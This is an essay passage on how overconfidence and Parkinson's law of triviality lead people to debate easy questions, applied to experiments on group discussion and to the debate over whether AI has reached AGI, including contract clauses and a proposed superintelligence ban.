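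Machines may have learned to converse before they learned to move well because they have far more written language to learn from than records of what people's muscles do when they catch a falling cup. Evolution predicts the same order, since language is much younger than walking, so the order alone can't decide between the two explanations. Under either one, the effort a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. A person who finds tenancy law exhausting may be too impressed by a chatbot that copes with it, and someone who has learned that "easy things are hard" may be too sure that a machine will never manage the easy ones.

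### Confidence and knowledge

Feeling able to judge can do harm when the people who feel it most strongly know least, as Light, Fernbach and colleagues (2022) report is true in some areas in *Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues*. Across five studies, the researchers measured how strongly people opposed the scientific consensus on seven issues, such as genetically modified food, and on COVID-19 vaccines and precautions. They also measured how much people knew and how much they thought they knew. The strongest opponents of the consensus scored lowest on actual knowledge but rated their own knowledge highest.

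In a Portland State University article, *Overconfidence bolsters anti-scientific views, new PSU study finds*, Light suggests that teaching people the facts has worked poorly because those who think they already know a lot have little reason to learn. That is plausible, but the causation could also run the other way, with people first rejecting a consensus for other reasons and then coming to feel well informed about it.

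By contrast, *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* found that people who thought they knew more were more likely to accept that genetically modified food is safe and that human activity is warming the planet. In *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues (2023) offer a possible way to reconcile these findings by suggesting that people with strong views may be more confident, whichever view they hold. If so, a listener can infer very little from a person's confidence about which side is right.

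The best-known claim in this area is the Dunning–Kruger effect. In 1999 the psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger reported that people who did badly on tests of logic, grammar and humour greatly overestimated how well they had done. Those in the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at about the 62nd. Dunning and Kruger argued that the skill needed to get an answer right is often the same skill needed to notice that it is wrong, so people who lack it make mistakes and fail to see them.

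Critics reply that much of the pattern would appear even if low scorers were no worse at judging themselves than anyone else. If everyone, regardless of ability, guessed that they were at the 60th percentile, the bottom quarter, whose true average is 12.5, would overestimate by 47.5 points, and the top quarter, at 87.5, would underestimate by 27.5. Regression to the mean adds to the pattern, because some people land in the bottom quarter partly through bad luck on the day, which lowers their score but not their opinion of themselves.

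Researchers can remove the effect of luck by sorting people on one half of a test and measuring them on the other. This does not correct for everyone guessing alike, so they must also check whether low scorers' guesses are less accurate than that shared habit would make them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* accepts that regression explains part of the effect, but describes the size of that part as debated. Even in the invented example, people guess ten points too high on average. The objection therefore doesn't challenge general overconfidence, and casts doubt only on the idea that incompetence makes people especially unable to see their own failings. It also matters less for the findings of Light and colleagues, who compared people by how strongly they opposed a consensus rather than by their scores.

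### Where there is no consensus

None of these results applies directly to the question of whether a chatbot is intelligent. Light and colleagues needed a consensus to identify who opposed it. Researchers disagree about whether current systems are intelligent, so many experts agree with a confident lay person on either side, and calling that person overconfident because of their verdict would only be taking sides.

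Parts of the question do have known answers, however, including how a chatbot produces its replies, which most Americans in the Searchlight poll got wrong. A researcher could ask people how well they understand this, test them on it, and see whether those who most overestimate their understanding also hold the firmest opinions about machine intelligence. Such a study would not require agreement about what intelligence is.

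The illusion of explanatory depth is easier to apply to intelligence, because it compares people's ratings of their own understanding before and after they try to explain something. Zeveney and Marsh chose mental disorders because specialists understand them poorly, and the illusion still appeared. It was smaller, apparently because people knew the subject was obscure and rated themselves lower from the start. The size of the illusion for intelligence may therefore depend on whether people think of intelligence as obscure, like schizophrenia, or familiar, like a zip. They discuss it easily, which suggests that they find it familiar, though this is a guess.

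Even agreement among experts might change few minds. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, participants judged 60 claims in a mock social-media feed. Nearly everyone moved towards a consensus, but they moved further on claims with a more knowable answer. People who see whether something is intelligent as a matter of opinion would have less reason to move.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* notes that researchers have found the illusion of explanatory depth in experts as well as novices. *The Flatland Fallacy* argues that psychologists, who have the same kind of minds as the people they study, are also prone to feel that a simple account explains a complex phenomenon. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, suggests that scientists' explanations may have nearly as many gaps as other people's, and that science works because scientists have learned to draw on what others understand. A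 physicist who is unsure about a reactor's cooling system can ask somebody who knows. The brother could ask a psychologist how people understand a lease, but he would first have to notice that he doesn't know, and different psychologists might give him different answers.

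## Why groups talk longest about what is easiest to grasp

People usually talk about subjects they feel able to judge and keep quiet about the rest. In a meeting, this can determine how much time each subject gets, regardless of its importance. The best-known account of this pattern is a joke from the 1950s about a committee, a nuclear reactor and a bicycle shed.

### The reactor, the shed and the coffee

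Parkinson (1957) invented an eleven-member finance committee in *Parkinson's Law*, a satire on administration. Item nine on its agenda is a $10,000,000 contract for an atomic reactor. Four members, including the chairman, don't know what a reactor is, and three more don't know what it is for. Of the other four, only two have any idea what one should cost.

One of these two, Mr Isaacson, says he would have preferred other contractors and advisers. The chairman answers that it is too late, since the committee would have to pay for the same advice twice. The other, Mr Brickworth, has better objections. He distrusts such a round figure and wonders why the plan sets aside so much for "contingencies". But he would have to begin by explaining what a reactor is, and nobody there would admit to not knowing. So he says he has no comment, and the committee approves the contract after two and a half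 minutes.

Item ten is a bicycle shed for the clerical staff, at $2,350. Members argue about whether the roof should be aluminium, asbestos or galvanised iron, and one asks whether the staff need a shed at all. The discussion takes 45 minutes and may save $300. Item eleven is coffee for another committee's meetings, at $4.75 a month. The members discuss it for 75 minutes, then ask the secretary for more information and put off the decision.

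Parkinson called this the law of triviality and wrote that the time a committee spends on an item "will be in inverse proportion to the sum involved". He evidently meant only that cheaper items get more time, since his own figures don't fit a strict inverse proportion. If a $2,350 shed takes 45 minutes, the coffee, at $57 a year, would take about 31 hours and the reactor less than a second.

This pattern does not hold for very small sums. Parkinson supposed that a committee would approve a $20 item in two and a half minutes, as quickly as the reactor, because members would think it beneath their notice. He called the sum at which this happens the point of vanishing interest, and guessed that it is about what a member would lose on a bet or give to charity without minding. He said that if the point were $35, a treasurer with an item of $62.80 could save everyone's time by splitting it in two.

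In the story, either an item's cost or how easy it is to understand might explain how long the committee discusses it. The reactor is both the most expensive item and the hardest to understand, so the committee would behave the same way under either explanation. A plain office building costing $10,000,000 would distinguish the two. The members should approve it quickly if the problem is that they can't think in millions, but argue about it all afternoon if they talk about whatever they can picture. People who cite the law today mostly mean ease of understanding.

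### How the bicycle shed reached software

The Danish programmer Poul-Henning Kamp introduced Parkinson's shed example to software in an email to his fellow developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system. In *Why Should I Care What Color the Bikeshed Is?*, Kamp (1999) complained about the many objections to a proposal he thought sound. The proposal was to let "sleep", a command that makes a computer wait for a given number of seconds, accept fractions of a second. By Kamp's account, the change would match two related systems and break no existing program. The developers still argued about it for days, perhaps weeks. Programmers now call this sort of argument "bikeshedding" and usually describe it as an argument about the shed's colour, though Parkinson's committee never mentions colour.

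Kamp argued that anyone can build a bicycle shed over a weekend, so however good a proposal for one is, somebody will use it to show that he is paying attention and doing his job. Danes call this "setting your fingerprint", and Kamp compared it to leaving footprints in wet cement. He didn't know why longtime developers were so angry when a newcomer made a small change that they had never bothered to make themselves. He guessed that they might be frustrated at having contributed little lately, or just grumpy.

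Kamp credited Parkinson with the idea that people can't grasp anything as complicated as a power plant and assume somebody else has checked it. The original chapter gives a less flattering reason for the committee members' silence, that they are hiding their ignorance. The two kinds of silence look alike from outside, but a chairman could tell them apart by letting members send in anonymous questions before the meeting. Embarrassed members might ask basic questions, such as what a reactor is, while those who trust the checking would have little to ask.

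### Why the talk starts and why it doesn't stop

Any member who knows what a roof is for can speak about the shed, but few know roughly what reactors cost and why, which they need to know to speak usefully about the reactor. This difference alone would lead more members to speak about the shed.

Members also want to be seen contributing. After Parkinson's committee approves the reactor, some members wonder whether they have done their share and want to show that they are alert before the meeting ends, and the shed is their next chance to do so. So a quick decision on a hard item can lengthen discussion of the easy one that follows, and the order of the agenda may matter more than Parkinson thought when he called it minor.

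Fear of embarrassment keeps people quiet about a reactor, because a wrong remark would expose their ignorance to the few people who know better. They can talk about a roof more freely, since a mistake there passes for just another opinion. They may well overrate their understanding of roofs too, through the illusion of explanatory depth, but nobody at a committee meeting will ask them to explain how a roof works.

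Finally, a discussion is harder to end when everyone can follow it. The chairman ends the reactor discussion by asking whether anyone else wishes to speak, and nobody does. With the shed, somebody always does, and the argument can't be settled with facts because there is no agreed way to prove that aluminium is better than iron. A mailing list has no chairman, and a message that takes a minute or two to write uses the time of everyone who has to read it. Kamp proposed a mock warning to writers that several hundred thousand people would each spend at least ten seconds reading their email. At ten seconds each, even 100,000 readers would lose a total of about 278 hours, or seven working weeks.

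### A small model of speaking time

The part about knowledge is simple enough to put into a formula. The model here is only an illustration, with invented numbers:

speaking time on an item = number of members who know enough to speak × minutes per speaker

Each item has a threshold, the least a member must know before he will speak about it. Suppose anyone above the threshold talks for seven minutes. On Parkinson's committee of eleven, two members know enough about the reactor and all eleven know enough about coffee. Parkinson remarks that some members might not know asbestos from galvanised iron, so suppose seven can discuss the roof.

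| Item | Cost | Members above the threshold | Minutes in the model | Minutes in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | $10,000,000 | 2 | 14 | 2½ |
| Bicycle shed | $2,350 | 7 | 49 | 45 |
| Coffee | $57 a year | 11 | 77 | 75 |

The model's close match for the shed and the coffee isn't evidence for it, because the seven minutes and the seven members were chosen to produce that match. If the length of discussion depended only on knowledge, the reactor would get 14 minutes, but it gets two and a half. Brickworth's silence accounts for seven of the missing minutes, and the chairman's brisk reply to Isaacson accounts for most of the rest. So even in the story, lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain how quickly the reactor is approved.

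The predicted discussion time does not depend on an item's importance. It would be 14 minutes for the reactor whether the reactor cost $100 or a billion dollars. The time increases when more members reach the threshold. If a one-page briefing on reactor costs brought three more members up to it, the predicted time would rise to 35 minutes.

Leaving out importance also makes the model wrong about very small sums. Everyone can discuss a $10 item, so the model predicts 77 minutes of discussion, whereas Parkinson expected the item to pass almost at once. If he was right, people do consider how much is at stake, at least when the amount is very small.

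### What experiments have tested

Parkinson's claim that a vast research establishment was behind his book was part of the joke. Psychologists and economists have since tested several parts of the law, mostly without having it in mind.

The best evidence on knowledge concerns facts that everyone in a group already knows. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, started from the idea that a fact is more likely to be mentioned when more members know it. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all four members of a group has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact that only one member knows. Members also tend to mention facts that favour what they already prefer.

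To test this, they had groups of four students choose among three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points to four each for B and C. In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of A's good points, a different two for each person. The members of each group still had every fact between them, so a thorough discussion would have revealed that A was best.

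Only 18% of the 38 groups with scattered information chose A, compared with 83% of the 18 groups in which everyone had read everything. In one version of the scattered condition, the share of members who preferred B rose from 61% to 75% during the discussion. Participants had even been told beforehand that their colleagues might have information they lacked.

Stasser and Titus recorded what people chose and remembered, but not what they said. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, examined the discussions of three-person groups that had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about the information that all three members had from the start, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* reports that groups with a financial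 incentive to choose well still picked the worse option most of the time.

These experiments support the idea that groups talk about what many members know. They don't show that groups spend longer on easy items, because each group had only one decision to make. A fact that everybody knows isn't necessarily easier to understand, either. A candidate's grade average is as easy to grasp when one member knows it as when four do.

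The results suggest why Brickworth says nothing. All seven groups that chose A despite the scattered information happened to include at least two members who already favoured A. Brickworth might have spoken if he had had an ally, but the only other member who knew what a reactor should cost complained about the contractors instead.

#### Too much information or too little

A second part of the law is that people spend too long on small decisions and too little time on large ones. Descamps, Massoni and Page (2021), in *Learning to hesitate*, found something similar in an experiment with 162 students at an Australian university. A computer picked one of two urns at random, one with six white balls and four black, the other with four white and six black. Before guessing which urn it was, a student could pay to see balls drawn from it one at a time, with each ball put back before the next draw.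 A correct guess earned 20 Australian dollars, and each ball cost ten cents, 50 cents or a dollar, depending on the group.

If each ball costs a dollar, the student does best to look at one and guess, which is right 60% of the time. A second ball doesn't improve the odds by itself, because it either matches the first and leaves the guess unchanged, or differs and cancels the first out. If each ball costs ten cents, the student does best to keep looking until one colour is ahead by five. That takes about 19 balls on average and makes the guess about 88% likely to be right.

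The students didn't vary their behaviour enough. They looked at about four balls when it was best to look at one, and about nine when it was best to look at 19. At 50 cents a ball, they looked at between six and seven, when the ideal average was just under four. Descamps and colleagues estimated that these mistakes lost the students between 10% and 25% of what they could have earned. Over 80 rounds, the students got better when the balls were expensive, but not when they were cheap.

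This only loosely resembles a committee spending more time on a shed than on a reactor. Only the price of information differed between the groups. The prize was the same, so no group's decision mattered more than another's. Each student also decided alone, without colleagues to impress or be embarrassed by.

The published paper attributes the pattern to random errors in judging whether to go on. Someone who should stop after one ball can hardly stop too early, so nearly all of his mistakes make him look at too many. Someone who should look at 19 balls has 18 earlier chances to stop by mistake. If he has a 5% chance of doing so after each ball, he will reach the nineteenth only about 40% of the time. Random errors could therefore lead a committee to spend too long on simple matters and too little time on complicated ones, even without vanity or fear.

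An aversion to unknown odds could have a similar effect. In *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022) showed mathematically that someone who always plans for the worst case tends to gather information for too long when uncertainty is modest, and may stop too soon when it is high. This result describes an imagined decision maker, and it would take an experiment to show that committee members behave the same way.

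#### Small choices that turn out to be hard

In *Decision Quicksand*, Sela and Berger (2012) asked why people get stuck on small choices, such as which toothbrush to buy. They proposed that people expect important decisions to be hard, and so take unexpected difficulty as a sign that a decision is important. Of the 80 people they surveyed, 91% agreed that important decisions should generally be harder.

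In the clearest test, 264 people chose between two flights. Among those told that the trip was unimportant, putting the details in small, faint type raised the average time from 36 seconds to 51, and people also rated the choice as more important. Warning them that the type might be hard to read brought the time back to about 37 seconds, presumably because they then blamed the type for the difficulty. When the trip was important, people took about 45 seconds with either type. In another experiment, a clock that ran four times too fast made people spend longer on a hard but unimportant choice, 75 seconds on average instead of 47. Feeling that they had already spent a lot of time on it seems to have made them spend more.

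These experiments support the claim that trivial matters can take longer than important ones, but for a different reason from Parkinson's. His committee members talk about the shed because it is easy. The people in the experiments took longer over a small choice because it was harder than they expected, and when the choices were easy to read or compare, they took longer over the important ones. Both accounts could be right if people start talking because a subject is easy and then continue because they disagree. A member who expected to approve the shed in a minute might find that his colleagues can't agree on a roof, and conclude that the roof must matter. This is a guess about groups, based on experiments on individuals whose decisions took about a minute.

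#### An easier question in place of a harder one

Groups can also discuss an easy question while believing they are discussing a hard one. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed in 2002 that people who face a difficult question often answer a related, easier one without noticing. One of their examples came from a study by Fritz Strack and colleagues, who asked students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The two answers were barely related when the happiness question came first, but closely related when the dating question came first, as if many students had then judged their lives by their love lives.

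Isaacson may be doing the same thing. The committee has to decide whether the reactor is a sound purchase, and he answers by saying whom he would rather have hired. If the other members had joined in, they could have spent an hour on item nine without discussing the reactor. Anyone timing the discussion would then have thought the committee took its most important decision seriously.

Substitution therefore weakens the link between a discussion's length and its quality, but it doesn't support Parkinson's claim about which items get the most time. The study of happiness and dates also doesn't show that groups substitute questions. A group might be better than an individual at avoiding substitution, since one member can point out that another has changed the subject.

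### Objections to the law

In the committee's defense, two and a half minutes may have been enough for the reactor. A subcommittee had already reported on it, a professor had approved its design, and an engineer and a geophysicist had given advice on the site. Nine people who don't know what a reactor should cost would have added little by discussing it. They could improve the plan for the shed, and in a sense they did, by saving $300. Eleven people talking for 45 minutes use a little over eight hours of working time, so they saved about $36 an hour, far more than most people earned in 1957. The coffee discussion is harder to defend, because cancelling the coffee altogether would have saved about $4 in the first year for each hour of members' time, and they didn't even reach a decision.

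But the same arithmetic suggests that the committee passed the reactor too quickly. One per cent of its price is $100,000. Another 45 minutes on the reactor would have been worth as much as the debate about the shed if the committee had about one chance in 330 of saving that much. Given Brickworth's doubts about the contingencies, the odds were surely better. So deference justifies the silence of the nine, but not of Brickworth, the one member with good questions. Deference is also safe only if somebody has actually checked the proposal. If the committee relies on the subcommittee, which relied on the professor, who looked only at the design, nobody may have checked the price.

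A more basic objection is that calling a matter trivial assumes it is unimportant, which may be the point in dispute. A cheap item can still be important. When Mr Daring says that the staff will want garages next, he is worrying about a precedent, which could cost far more than $2,350. A clerk whose bicycle rusts in the rain wouldn't call the shed trivial either. In Kamp's case, someone might have objected that programs written for the new "sleep" would fail on systems that still had the old one. That objection might have been poor, but it would have been about the substance of the change.

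The software company Test Double (2019) describes "bike shedding" as a phrase that frustrated engineers use both to complain about a discussion and to steer it. The first person to use it also implies that everyone still talking has a poor sense of priorities, which is sometimes true. But a person who calls an argument bikeshedding, whether it is about a roof or the definition of AGI, should still explain why they think nothing important depends on it.

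The law is also hard to refute as stated. A defender can explain a short discussion of a large item by saying it was too hard, and a short discussion of a small item by saying the sum was too small to matter. Only a long discussion of something large and complicated would count against the law, and even then a defender could say that the members had substituted an easier question. People probably also overestimate how often the law holds, because they remember the hour spent discussing coffee and forget the dozens of small items approved without discussion.

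None of the experiments described here gave a group several items of different importance and timed the discussion of each. In such an experiment, a researcher could first ask members privately how much harm a wrong decision on each item would do and how well they understood the item. The agenda would need some important items that are easy to understand and some unimportant ones that are hard. If discussion time then followed the members' understanding more closely than their own ratings of importance, it would be hard to attribute the result to an outsider's opinion of what is trivial.

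## Easy and hard questions in the debate about AGI

Anyone can join the debate about AGI, and no one decides what gets discussed. If the law of triviality applies to it, people will spend most of their time on the questions that take the least knowledge to discuss. "Is this AGI yet?" seems to be one of them, because almost anyone who has used a chatbot for a few evenings feels able to try answering it, though it is hard to answer well.

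### Three pairs of questions

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. People could therefore agree or disagree with them immediately.

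It takes longer to find out how well the model's skill transfers to new tasks. AGI Society cites ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model explores unfamiliar environments, works out the goal without instructions and plans how to reach it. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects models to the test, and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. Interpreting these scores requires knowing what the connecting software does, how closely the training material resembled the test, and how people perform on it. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. A company that wants to give the model unfamiliar work needs to know which score better describes its own set-up, and it can't learn that from being told the model is AGI. Even the test's makers warn that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

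The computer scientist Ben Recht warns in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that a continued focus on imminent AGI could confuse people about the technology they already have and obscure its effects on society.

Blunders are even easier to discuss. In 2024 people shared screenshots of chatbots miscounting the letter r in "strawberry", a mistake any reader could see. But such screenshots hardly help to tell a bad chatbot from a very good one, because a popular chatbot will produce funny mistakes at almost any error rate. A chatbot that answers 100 million questions a day makes ten million mistakes if it gets one in ten wrong, and still makes a thousand if it gets one in 100,000 wrong.

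Measuring the error rate means choosing a fair sample of tasks, deciding what counts as an error and accounting for the uncertainty of small samples. If the tenant's chatbot fails on one of twelve leases, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 38%. Rates also differ between kinds of work. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. Someone who judges the model by one blunder or one brilliant proof is likely to trust it with the wrong jobs. A blunder can still suggest what to test. The strawberry mistake, for instance, probably arose because language models process text in chunks that are often several letters long.

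The brother's remark that the chatbot "only predicts words" has equivalents in politics. Townhall's *Bernie Sanders’ War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign* (2026), an opinion column against a bill to ban superintelligent AI, describes today's systems as tools for pattern recognition and prediction, and as "massively complex 'if-then' trees". A reader can repeat this description without having examined a neural network. To find out what a network computes, researchers have to measure its internal activity, alter that activity and check whether the output changes as they predicted, as Li and colleagues did with their Othello network. This requires access to the network and knowledge of neural networks and experimental design.

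Many AI systems work in ways that even specialists only partly understand. According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), this is why Google DeepMind researchers chose to define AGI by what a system can do. They allowed that better methods for studying networks might one day justify a definition that also includes how a system works.

The columnist uses the easy description to argue that warnings about AI are partly marketing. Companies may well gain from sounding dangerous. But we can't tell from the description whether a system can break into a computer, since a program that correctly predicts what a skilled intruder would type next has written a working attack. A senator deciding how to vote on the bill would need test results to find that out.

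### What people mean by AGI

People who argue about whether a model is AGI may define the term differently, even though they tend to assume that they share the concept. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) calls this the illusion of consensus, in which a shared term gives a false impression that people agree on their goals. For example, OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The AI researcher François Chollet, who devised the first ARC test, defines it as a system that can efficiently learn skills outside its training data. Two laboratories that both say they are building AGI could therefore be working on different things.

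Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think most mentions of AGI have this fault, at least where writers repeat claims about AGI without questioning them. They give no count, and that qualification makes their statement nearly true by definition.

The illusion of consensus also differs from Parkinson's problem because his committee talked too much about the shed, whereas people who wrongly believe they agree will talk too little about what they want from AI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want more open argument about that. They compare AGI with privacy and fairness, where disagreement often reflects conflicting values, not just confusion. They recommend that researchers name specific goals, pursue several of them and let more people help choose them.

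Their paper shows that the harder questions have definition problems too. It lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including doing many kinds of task, handling data the model did not see in training, and accepting several types of input. Anyone who asks how well a skill transfers has to say which of these they mean.

Some disagreements about the word "intelligence" rest on disagreements about facts. In *Science*, Mitchell (2024) contrasted the views of many AI practitioners with those of people who study human and animal cognition. Practitioners often treat intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve a goal or maximise a reward, as Legg and Hutter did. This leads some of them to expect that a machine with general intelligence would use that ability to improve its own software and soon far surpass people.

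According to Mitchell, most cognitive scientists see intelligence as a mix of general and specialised abilities suited to a particular way of life, not as a single quantity that can simply be increased. Many also doubt that it can exist apart from a body and a society. If they are right, making itself smarter might be about as hard for a machine as re-engineering our brains would be for us.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) reports a METR estimate from November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. So AI does speed up its own improvement, but it is less clear whether this counts against Mitchell. She allowed that people have made themselves collectively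 more intelligent with tools such as computers, and an AI that helps engineers build its successor may be another such tool. She doubted that there would be a sudden leap, and a doubled rate of progress is much less than that.

Mitchell also describes how the meaning of general intelligence has changed. In 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted that within eight years a machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. Physical work turned out to be very hard for machines, and researchers narrowed the definition of AGI to "cognitive" tasks. A prediction that sounds the same as one from decades ago may therefore be much easier to fulfil.

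Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues in a 2026 essay that the term "AGI" has become almost useless. Its vagueness hardly mattered when researchers began using it in the early 2000s, because they could only build systems for narrow tasks such as filtering spam or recognising postcodes, and every definition of AGI was far off. Toner compares the concept to a cloud, which one can point to from a distance but not from inside. AI's abilities turned out to be very uneven, so today's best systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others, and "AGI" now suggests different things to different listeners.

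She recommends naming the milestone one has in mind, such as AI that fully automates AI research, AI as adaptable as people, AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, or conscious AI.

One objection in *AGI is Here*, an online discussion, is that "AGI" still plainly means the opposite of narrow AI, so some definitions are just wrong. But the discussion also describes narrow AI as AI that can match people at some things and not at others. By that standard, today's uneven systems are still narrow, although few people would put them in the same category as a spam filter. The contrast worked well when every system was clearly on one side of it.

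### Whether disagreement shows that AGI is near

If people argue about AGI more as it gets closer, their arguments might be evidence that it is near. The forum post *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near* compares AGI to a holiday in New York. Travellers who live far away easily agree to go there. As the trip gets closer, they disagree about whether they meant the state or the city, then which theatre, and finally which seats. On this view, people argue about whether AGI has arrived because it is already so close that the word no longer distinguishes anything.

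In the discussion that followed, the writer put the argument in terms of a likelihood ratio:

V = (chance of contention if AGI has not arrived) ÷ (chance of contention if it has)

If p is the probability that someone gave to AGI's arrival before noticing the contention, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

1 ÷ (1 + V × (1 − p) ÷ p)

Suppose p is 10%, and widespread contention is 90% likely if AGI has arrived but only 18% likely if it hasn't. V is then 0.2, and observing contention raises the probability that AGI has arrived to about 36%. If publicity about AI would make people argue anyway, so that contention is 80% likely without AGI, V is about 0.89 and the probability rises only to about 11%. For a given p, the result depends on V, which nobody has measured.

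The writer adds that the new probability falls as the earlier one rises, but under the formula it rises too. With V at 0.2, someone who started at 50% ends at 83%. The formula also gives the probability that AGI has arrived, while the title says only that it is near.

One reader replied that people disagree heavily about what the Second Coming will look like, so it must be about to happen. The writer answered that the Second Coming has a much lower starting probability, at least among the forum's readers. This is a fair use of the formula, since one in a million would rise only to about five in a million at the same V. But the result then depends mostly on the starting probability. The example also shows that people can argue about an event for centuries before it happens, if it ever does, which is a reason to doubt that V is small.

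The same reader defined AGI as involving AIs that build Dyson spheres, vast structures that would capture a star's energy. He said other people's arguments about AGI gave him no reason to expect a Dyson sphere soon. The writer conceded this, saying that such arguments are informative only about the average meaning of "AGI". Another reader thought AGI was too poorly specified to have a probability.

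This reasoning may also count the same evidence twice. People argue about AGI largely because models now do things that once seemed far off, so anyone who has already considered those achievements when choosing p learns little more from the arguments. The New York comparison still explains well why the arguments multiply, and it closely resembles Toner's cloud. Toner concludes from the cloud that we should use more specific words, which seems safer than concluding anything about dates.

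### When a definition decides something

In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to calling the debate over AGI's definition bikeshedding. They argue that a company's declaration that it has built AGI is "not an actionable event" and has no implications for businesses or policymakers. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), they expect AI's effects to depend on its gradual spread rather than a sudden breakthrough.

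This was wrong about at least one business when they published it in the spring of 2025. For years OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had included a clause under which Microsoft could lose some of its rights to OpenAI's models and products if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) describes how the two companies removed this risk in stages. In October 2025 Microsoft secured its rights until 2032. In April 2026 the companies dropped the requirement for OpenAI to announce AGI, along with the independent panel that was to rule on it.

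The clause is now gone, as The Decoder reports. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

While the clause was in force, lawyers had good reason to study the meaning of "AGI". The companies then replaced the word with dates and a cap, which they could do without agreeing on what it meant. This may not be possible in other disputes. Mint's *How OpenAI’s Sam Altman is redefining AGI with 5 guiding principles* reports that OpenAI's interpretation of AGI was central to Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which went to trial in April 2026.

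Laws are a stronger case because people can go to prison over a definition. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence as a system with capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or one that could easily be modified to have them. A system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also count. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

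This definition covers much of what people usually call AGI because it includes the word "match". Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report from the day the sponsors unveiled the bill, gives the definition as a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. The reporter may only have shortened the definition. But if the bill itself uses "exceeds", a company whose model only matched human ability would be exempt from that part of the ban.

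Another part of the bill might apply to the company anyway. Reason reports that the bill also bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits, the first being the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors say in their press release that today's models can already automate such research. On that reading of "automate", the bill would outlaw systems now in use, and the word's meaning would matter much more than the choice between "match" and "exceed". Automated AI research is also one of the specific milestones that Toner would use in place of AGI, so more specific terms need definitions too.

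The Townhall columnist says that the definition could cover the software in ordinary computers and smartphones. A calculator does exceed people at arithmetic, but the sponsors' summary requires a broad range of tasks. It is harder to decide how wide that range must be, because the summary doesn't define "broad". In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Pei Wang says it is "simply impossible" to write a regulation that fits every definition of AGI. A legislator therefore has to choose one definition, and that choice determines who breaks the law.

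Voluntary limits on AI's intelligence would face a similar problem, because companies could not keep to a limit without some way to measure how close they were to it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, want AI companies to agree on such limits, with safeguards in place before each step up.

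A new official name for AI could cause confusion without changing any law. One legal definition of AI, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, which would include a spam filter. If the government kept this definition but told its agencies to call all AI "super intelligence", the name would cover both an agency's spam filter and the superintelligence that Sanders and Casar proposed imprisoning people for building.

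### Would the answer change anything?

A simple way to tell whether a question about AGI is trivial is to write down what somebody would do or expect if the answer were yes, and then what they would do or expect if it were no. If the two notes are the same, settling the question would not change a decision or a prediction, so it can wait.

| Question | What the answer could change |
|---|---|
| Is GPT-6 Astra AGI? | Very little by itself, now that the Microsoft clause has gone |
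| Does a ban cover AI that matches people, or only AI that exceeds them? | Whether some developers risk prison |
| Should agencies call all AI "super intelligence"? | Nobody's legal rights, but perhaps what the public believes |
| How often does a chatbot miss a deadline in a lease? | Whether the tenant pays a lawyer to check |
| Can AI speed up its own improvement? | Forecasts of how capable AI will be in a few years |

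The answer depends on who is asking and when. Whether OpenAI had reached AGI mattered a great deal to Microsoft in early 2025 but never mattered to the tenant. Some questions that are entirely about words also pass the test. In a comment thread on the blog Astral Codex Ten, readers discussed a bet on whether AI would replace knowledge workers. Before they could set the odds, they had to ask whether to count every job or only every type of job, and what it means to "replace" a worker, because the answers could change who won.

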